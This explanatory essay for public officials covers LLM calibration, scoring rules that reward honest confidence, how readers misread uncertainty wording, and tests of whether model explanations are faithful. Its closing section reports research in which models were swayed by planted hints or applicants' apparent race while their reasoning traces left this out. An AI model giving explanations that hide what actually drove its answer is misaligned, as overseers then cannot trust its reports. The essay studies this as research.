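A model's internal state can contain better information about its chance of being right than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three small open models using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question). One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In the main example, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual rate, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

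Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If models based their stated confidence on the information that predicts accuracy, the two directions should be similar. Miao and Ungar found that the cosine similarity of the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were perpendicular, was below 0.04. The model therefore encodes its chance of being right and the confidence it will state almost independently.

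The researchers could also change the model's stated confidence by adding or subtracting a multiple of the confidence direction. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence to values between 23.1% and 99.0%. When they used the accuracy probe to decide how much to add or subtract, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

They also found that the alignment between the directions for confidence and accuracy depended on when the model rated itself. When it only rated its chance of answering correctly, the two were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. This could be a reason to ask for the rating separately, but the figures come from one small model with no chat training and may not carry over to large reasoning models. The reasoning models in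 Michael and colleagues' study gave answers and ratings together, and they were the better calibrated ones.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes a similar comparison for forecasts, again with a small model. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes did better than stated confidence in three domains.

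Some of the probe's advantage comes from being fitted to past results, which show how often the model is right. A council with a long record of the model's forecasts could make a similar correction by reading a stated "93%" as 70%. On the main forecasting test, the probe was no better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But correcting the stated numbers would fail on questions from the broadcaster Al Jazeera, a source new to the model, because stated confidence ranked those answers little better than chance and relabelling the numbers cannot improve the ranking.

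Officials can't run probes on ChatGPT or Claude because they have no access to the activations. Developers do, and could use probes to show users a better confidence estimate than the one the model writes.

### How training rewards confident guessing

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which tends to give it calibrated token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real text. If the model were systematically too sure or not sure enough, rescaling its probabilities would lower the penalty, so training would push it toward that correction.

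A calibrated model still makes mistakes. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern, so it depends on having read it. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant and usually makes its calibration worse. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and less well calibrated afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage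 points on average, but the calibration error of the token probabilities rose by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of error.

Training on human approval is one likely cause of overconfidence. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to earn high scores from it. If people prefer firm answers, the main model learns to sound firm. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues in which scoring models often favoured confident answers, whether or not they were right.

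Right-or-wrong grading has a similar effect. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing, and guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, could give any credit for "I don't know". An honest model would therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guessed. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements would not change this as long as the main rankings reward guessing. This may help explain why the models that Majithia and colleagues tested on British government services almost never declined to answer. However, three of the four researchers on the Kalai paper worked at OpenAI, and they put much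 of the blame on the benchmarks, even though companies choose how much to train for them.

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were in an answer that appeared either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. When models chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, their confidence was on average 26.8 percentage points higher for their "own" answers. This average over six models is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 26%", but the difference for one model, Qwen3 30B, was 46 points. When models gave percentages instead of phrases, the average difference was 18.1 points. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the difference ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points, depending on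 the method.

The researchers attributed each of the four options to the model in turn, so its "own" answers included ones it would not have chosen. Its confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

An official can therefore take the simple precaution of pasting the model's answer into a new conversation, as if he had written it himself, and asking how likely it is to be right. The totals show that he should still expect the estimate to be too high.

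### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should penalise wrong answers, and that the instructions should tell the model how large the penalty is. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

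p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives:

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.2 points and should answer. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and a threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

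The best threshold depends on what the answer is for. An official collecting ideas for a first draft may accept 0.5, while a benefits office telling someone whether she qualifies should want 0.9 or more. A single model could serve both if it followed the threshold in its instructions. Asking it to do so isn't enough, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays show, so it has to learn this in training. Training a model to reason doesn't reliably teach it either. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which reasoning training often made models worse at declining questions they should not answer.

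Declining to answer also hides how likely the model is to be right. With a threshold of 0.75, the model's response is "I don't know" whether its chance of being right is 74% or 4%. A council considering a congestion charge would rather have that probability.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani and colleagues train the model to give that number. The model writes an answer and a confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score for that answer:

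reward = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, and one with a 50% chance has an expected reward of 0.25. Under right-or-wrong grading, the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so training doesn't favor one stated confidence over another.

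Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were rewarded only for a small squared error, it could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Some other proper scoring rules can still favor this strategy even with the correctness part included. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

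This reward is closely related to the threshold scheme. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence q, counts it as answering whenever q is at least the threshold t, and averages the reward over many values of t. If each threshold has the weight 2(1 − t), the average is exactly correctness minus squared error, since a correct answer earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer loses q². A model trained this way doesn't need to know the user's threshold, because the benefits office and the official with the first draft can each apply their own to the probability it states.

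Damani and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

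| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The right-or-wrong reward seems to have produced a model that gives 100% confidence almost every time, since its calibration error exactly equals the share of questions it got wrong, both familiar (0.37) and unfamiliar (0.46). Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error on familiar questions still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because it was right more often.

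Telling a model to think about its uncertainty helps much less than training it to. When the researchers asked the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. An official who adds "consider how sure you are" to a prompt should therefore not expect it to help much.

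### What still shifts the number

On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the new reward still had a calibration error of 0.21, about the same as an adviser whose 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time. It also still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Contested policy questions will often be unfamiliar too, and the method needs training questions with known answers. Developers can find plenty of those in trivia and mathematics, and some in past elections and economic data. There are far fewer about the effects of congestion charges, and none about whether a charge is fair.

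A model's stated confidence in a correct answer can also change with how the answer is worded, as Kim and Kang found when they gave models ready-made answers to rate. So two officials who put the same claim about traffic to the same model in different words may get different probabilities. Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

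A model's confidence can also change during a conversation without new evidence. The results on "own" answers suggest that a model will stand by what it has written. But models also tend towards sycophancy, bending their answers towards what the user seems to believe. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues see their finding as the opposite of this, but the user in their experiment only supplied an answer and never insisted on it. When users do argue, models can give up correct answers, according to a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues. If an official replies "Are you sure? That seems high" and the model lowers its forecast from 70% to 50%, it is responding to the official's doubts without any new information about traffic.

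Debate has raised models' confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates among ten models from early 2025 or before, on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, each model privately rated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the ratings should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, when each side had seen the other's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance at the end.

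Some of the models in these debates may have been stronger than their opponents, but that can't explain an average confidence above 50%. Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average rating started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. Humans are not much better at the start. College debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average.

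The models were rating their chance of winning a debate, not the chance that a policy would work, and newer models may behave differently. Still, if an official asks for the strongest case for a congestion charge and then for its odds of success, the model will be making its forecast just after arguing for one side. It would be safer to get the forecast first, in a separate conversation.

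## How officials and citizens read uncertainty statements

Readers can misunderstand a good forecast. Suppose an AI model has sound reasons for estimating a 70% chance that a congestion charge will cut traffic, but writes that the charge is "likely" to do so. One councillor may take "likely" to mean slightly better than even and another to mean nearly certain, so they would vote on different forecasts without knowing it.

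### One word, several official meanings

Organisations that publish many forecasts have tried to solve this by tying each phrase to a range of probabilities. The US intelligence community does so in Directive 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has its own scale.

| Directive 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
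|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | under 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | More likely than not | over 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | over 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | over 99% |

Each of the directive's ranges starts where the previous one ends, while the IPCC's overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" on the IPCC's scale. A forecast of 85% would be "very likely" in an American intelligence report but only "likely" in a climate report. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range for "likely" as 60–90% on NATO's scale and 66–90% on that of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). When a chatbot says "likely", it usually doesn't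 provide a scale.

People who aren't given a scale that links words like "likely" to probabilities interpret those words in their own way. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one reader for whom "likely" means at least 50% and another for whom it means at least 75%. Each reader may be fairly consistent from one report to the next, although some studies dispute this because interpretations change with context.

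### How far readers depart from the scales

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American scale on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Everyone read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. The other groups could open a table of the official ranges, hover over the phrase to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the phrase.

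The researchers scored each answer by how much the reader's range overlapped with the official one. For instance, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range shared 10 points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap was 53%. The average overlap was 32% for the words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The table and the pop-up helped much less.

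This scoring method lowers a reader's score for giving a narrower range than the official one. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% falls within the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the answers by the share of the reader's range that fell inside the official one. Agreement rose to 51% for the words alone, 60% for the table or the pop-up, and 82% for the brackets, leaving the order of the formats unchanged. Their measure is fairer, but it gives full marks both to someone who reads "likely" as 56–58% and to someone who reads it as 77–79%.

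Tables may fail because people don't open them. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues on the IPCC's scale, in which participants clicked on the table only one time in eight. Putting the numbers in brackets raised consistency with the IPCC's meanings from 27% to 40%, which is still low. The overlapping ranges may have confused people, and some may have read the climate statements in line with their politics. A councillor who dislikes congestion charges could also read statements about them in line with that view.

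The errors also follow a pattern. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers of the IPCC's phrases take high probabilities as lower than the writer meant and low ones as higher. An official who reads that a scheme is "very unlikely" to fail will therefore tend to think failure more likely than the writer meant.

Writing "70%" instead of a word such as "likely" avoids most of this problem. Many professionals still prefer words because a number can look more exact than the evidence behind it, but a range such as "60–80%" would deal with that objection.

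### What "85% confident" refers to

People can interpret a chatbot's numerical confidence rating in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight young Americans mock-ups of a chatbot with confidence labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that matched the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

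Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the last one is worrying because an official who holds it will check least when the model is most confident, and models are often too confident on hard questions. Naming the event ("a 70% chance that traffic falls by at least 10%") would help, instead of attaching a percentage to the whole answer.

### Whether policymakers notice the width of a range

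A range also tells the reader how much weight to give an estimate. Suppose the council expects a charge to cut traffic by 5%, give or take a standard deviation of 5 points, and then reads a study that found a cut of 15%. If both sources of uncertainty follow a normal distribution, the council should move to an average of the two figures, weighted by precision:

new estimate = (5/5² + 15/s²) / (1/5² + 1/s²)

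Here s is the study's standard error, and the study's headline result is 15%. If s is 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 20%, and the council's new estimate is 13%. If s is 10 points, the interval runs from about −5% to 35%, and the new estimate is 7%. The council should therefore change its estimate four times as much in the first case as in the second.

In experiments reported in 2023, Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers took too little account of the width of the interval when they updated their beliefs on results like these. The researchers call this error variance neglect. The policymakers also responded more to good news than to bad. If a council wants its charge to work, both habits would lead it to give too much weight to a weak but encouraging study.

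So an AI adviser that reports "15% (95% CI: −5% to 35%)" is being honest but may not be much use. It could do the averaging itself and write that the study is too imprecise to raise the estimate much above 7%.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers often fear that stating uncertainty will reduce trust. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

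Those experiments were about facts and figures in the news. Warren and colleagues have since tested AI answers on 5,151 American adults who use generative AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong. Most answers showed high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

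Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers differed by nearly the same amount, so the confidence indicator and the answer's correctness had similarly small effects on the score. Even the low-confidence answers scored above the middle of the scale.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust, also on a five-point scale, rose by an average of 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Across both kinds of answer, it fell by 0.57 among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Displaying high confidence made the loss of trust slightly worse, but the error itself had a much larger effect. Participants had only just started using the chatbot, and an official who has used the same one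 for a year may react differently.

### What readers infer from a model's wording

Readers of AI advice rarely see a probability, so they judge the model's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared those judgements with the confidence implied by the models' token probabilities. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

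The researchers took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one got the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. Confidence based on the models' token probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. Readers therefore missed much of the information about likely errors that the token probabilities contained.

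In a second experiment, the answers opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty. When the researchers kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's token confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, but were no better at spotting errors in answers with long explanations.

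Matching the phrase to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they could tell when an answer was unreliable but could not improve on it. An official in that position needs a source to check or a colleague to ask.

Small differences in phrasing can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They also relied on it 68% of the time when it began "I would answer it's", which expresses no level of confidence. All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure"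 may therefore be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" clearly isn't.

In a September 2023 experiment, 404 Americans answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and were allowed to look things up. Most saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

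| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "There is uncertainty, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference. It also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for answers without hedges). People without AI did best, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

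### Marks on words and on links between claims

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. A model may assign high confidence to the claim that London has a congestion charge but low confidence to its estimate of how much of the fall in traffic the charge caused. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in more detail helps. The study used eight medical questions, four of which the AI answered wrongly, and split 192 participants into four equal groups.

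One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw individual words shaded red according to how unlikely the model was to write them. The fourth group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%, the false acceptance rate) as for correct ones (from 82.7% to 88.6%), though a table in the same paper gives a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47.2% to 58.3%. Readers may have taken the unshaded words as verified. That would be a mistake, because a model can write a false claim in very predictable words.

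With the diagram, participants agreed with the AI about as often but checked other sources less. They clicked on the AI's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any uncertainty marks, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Their checking was selective, as they searched more often when the AI was wrong. There is no sign that this made them more accurate, though it may have been an efficient use of time. None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without marks and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them.

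These results do not show that detail itself is the problem, because the groups saw different kinds of display, and the colour or the diagram may have caused the effects. The scoring methods also differed. Scores for the words came from token probabilities, and the rest came from the model's own stated estimates. The researchers defend this as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method. Before adding such marks to a tool, it would be safer for a department to measure how often users accept wrong answers and how much they check, because users who like a display may still make as many mistakes with it.

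### Hedging everything

An adviser who hedges every claim is hard to prove wrong. "The charge may reduce traffic" is compatible with a fall of 30%, a fall of 1% and a rise, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Commercial developers also have some reason to favour such statements. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable because confident errors damage trust, and the most cautious indicator possible would show low confidence for every answer.

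A hedge helps an official decide which answers to check only if other answers don't carry it. Hedging every answer invites the usual objection that it protects the adviser and tells the reader nothing. Suppose a model gives an official 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and she has time to check 25. If all 100 carry the same hedge, she has to pick at random and will find five errors on average. If the model hedges only 25 answers and 15 of those are wrong, she can check those 25 and find 15 errors.

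A blanket hedge can tell readers that the adviser is generally unreliable, which is worth knowing if they trust it too much. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge contained no information about whether that answer was right. Accuracy still improved, because the AI was wrong half the time and any nudge towards doubt was likely to help.

That benefit depends on how bad the adviser is. Within the "I'm not sure, but" group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). If r is the share of the AI's answers that are right, indiscriminate hedging helps only while:

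8.4 × (1 − r) > 3.0 × r

This gives r below about 74%, or below about 57% for the impersonal hedge. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people would probably start ignoring a hedge that appeared on every answer. Still, the figures suggest that as models improve, hedging every answer serves readers less well, because they give up more good advice to avoid fewer mistakes.

Sometimes a model can't distinguish one city's chances from another's and can only give every council the same estimate, such as a 60% chance that a policy will succeed. This is still better than saying the policy "may" work, though it will look like a blanket hedge. A council that requires a 75% chance before spending the money can see that 60% falls short, and someone can later check whether about six in ten of those forecasts came true.

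### A better sentence about the congestion charge

An AI adviser might easily produce this:

> Evidence from other cities suggests that a congestion charge could help to reduce traffic, although results may vary depending on local factors.

Every word of it is defensible, and a councillor who reads it knows no more than before. With invented figures, a useful version might be:

> If the council adopts the charge, there is a 70% chance that traffic entering the centre will fall by at least 10% within a year. The main doubt is whether the buses can carry the drivers who switch. If the operator cannot add rush-hour services, the chance drops to 50%.

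The 70% now refers to a specific event with a date, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for the size of the fall or the share of the answer that is accurate. The figure may not be calibrated, but the council can check later whether the event happened. The statement also replaces "local factors" with a question about buses, which someone can ask the operator before the vote. Asking is worthwhile if the answer could change the decision, as it could for a council that would go ahead at 60% but not at 50%.

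The official can also use the last clause to test the model, by asking what the chance would be if the operator did add the services. The answer has to be above 70%, whatever chance the model gives of the operator adding them. If the model puts the chance that the operator can't add them at one in three, for example, the answer should be 80%, since a third of 50% plus two thirds of 80% is 70%. If the model answers 70% again, its figures are inconsistent.

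## Whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons

The improved forecast for the council listed the buses as the main source of uncertainty. That is a reasonable concern, but the official can't tell from the sentence whether the buses affected the model's 70% figure. The number may have come from the way she phrased the question, with the model adding the buses because transport planners usually mention them.

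Officials use an adviser's reasons to decide when to overrule the advice. If a model says its forecast depends on the buses, officials would expect news from the bus operator to change it. But if the forecast really depends on something else, they can ring the operator and still not know whether the forecast is sound.

### Four things called an explanation

An official may receive any of four kinds of text and treat it as an explanation: a reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation written after the answer, or a list of sources.

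The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, and it becomes part of the input from which the model generates that answer. A wrong traffic figure in the trace can therefore carry over into the answer, and a reader may be able to see where the error came in. But the question is also part of the input, and it can influence the answer without leaving any sign in the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which traces led to correct answers without making sense to a reader.

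Most officials never see the model's reasoning trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what seems to be a summary. A summary can show roughly which considerations came up, but it may leave out the line that mattered.

If the official asks "why?" after the model answers, the model writes an explanation as new text, based on the conversation so far. A different model can also write the explanation. Palod and colleagues, for example, had DeepSeek V3 write justifications for answers that DeepSeek R1 had given. Such a text shows that someone can make a case for the answer. The official could instead ask for the explanation before the answer, but a request to explain can itself change the answer, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

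An AI tool with search finds documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model can then list them as sources. Without search, the model writes references the way it writes everything else, and some of them may not exist. In either case, a reader can use the list to check whether anyone else supports a claim, but the list doesn't show that the model's answer depended on those sources.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

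An explanation can be faithful (it reflects what produced the answer), plausible (it convinces a human reader), and correct (what it says is true).

Suppose the council uploads a traffic survey and the model misreads 12,000 cars a day as 120,000. It recommends a congestion charge "because 120,000 cars enter the centre every day". If that number did drive the recommendation, the explanation is faithful but false. It is plausible to anyone who hasn't read the survey, but an official who knows the survey will spot the mistake at once, which makes the explanation quite useful.

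Suppose the council listed three options, with the congestion charge first, and the model tends to favour whichever comes first. It recommends the charge and writes that traffic fell after London and Stockholm introduced theirs. This explanation is correct and plausible but unfaithful, because the model picked the charge for its place in the list. Fact-checking won't reveal this, and training on human approval would discourage the model from disclosing it.

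Plausibility is the only one of the three that a reader can judge just by reading, and it is weak evidence of the other two. It also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson, but a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed.

### Changing one detail

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment. The simplest test has four steps:

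1. Ask the model a question and keep its answer and explanation.
2. Change one detail that the explanation doesn't mention.
3. Ask again.
4. If the answer changes, the detail mattered and the explanation left it out.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automated the search for influences that models' reasoning never mentions, and found several in decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, for instance, five models' decisions depended partly on whether the applicant's name sounded Black, and some models' decisions on whether the applicant spoke Spanish. The effects were 3–5%, compared with 6–12% in an earlier study of the same hiring data, probably because reasoning before answering reduces the bias. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the most, often discussing demographic factors that the other models left out.

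Nobody could see an effect of that size in a single case. If a council reorders its three options once and gets a new recommendation, the change may be due to chance, because models can give different answers to the same question. If the model recommends the charge about half the time, each version needs around 1,250 independent runs before a 4-point difference reaches two standard errors. A ministry can do that many runs, but an official with a briefing due this afternoon will not.

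Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer. So a tester who changes "the mayor supports the charge" to "the mayor opposes the charge" also needs a control, such as rewording the sentence without changing its meaning, to see how often the answer changes for no good reason.

Another version lets the model choose the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for a small edit to the input that would change their answer, then checks whether it does. An official can do something similar in a few minutes. She asks what would make the model advise against the charge, and it answers that full buses would. She then opens a new conversation, adds that the buses are full, and asks the original question. If the model still recommends the charge, full buses probably matter less to its advice than it had indicated.

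### Planting a hint

Researchers can also insert the hidden influence themselves, so they know what to look for. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If it switches to that answer, the researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always "A", or told the model which answer the user favoured. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models justified their wrong answers while almost never mentioning the pattern in the samples or the user's preference. Both models are now old and lacked the long reasoning traces of later ones.

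Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports a similar test on reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Traces that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has given its real reasons.

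Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options. The other five added text, which changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate varied with the kind of hint but hardly at all with the size of the model.

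| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

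Officials will quite often write "our economist thinks the charge will work" or "last week you told us to go ahead" in a prompt, while few will paste in a stolen answer key. Models acknowledged the first two kinds of hint least often in their reasoning traces.

The figure for earlier conversations may be too low, though. Reordering the options, which added no text, still moved 186 answers to the target, and some of those switches were presumably due to chance. If chance also produced as many as 186 of the 650 switches, a trace that cited the hint for those would have been wrong, and the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

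The rise from 2025 to 2026 may not be progress, because DeepSeek R1 is in both studies and its rate went from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his standard for an acknowledgement was broader, and that the hosted model may have changed. The standard clearly matters, since the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% when any mention of the professor could count, but 53.9% when another model judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor. A trace that contains the professor's view, a plan to work the problem out independently, and then the professor's answer would pass the first standard but could fail the second.

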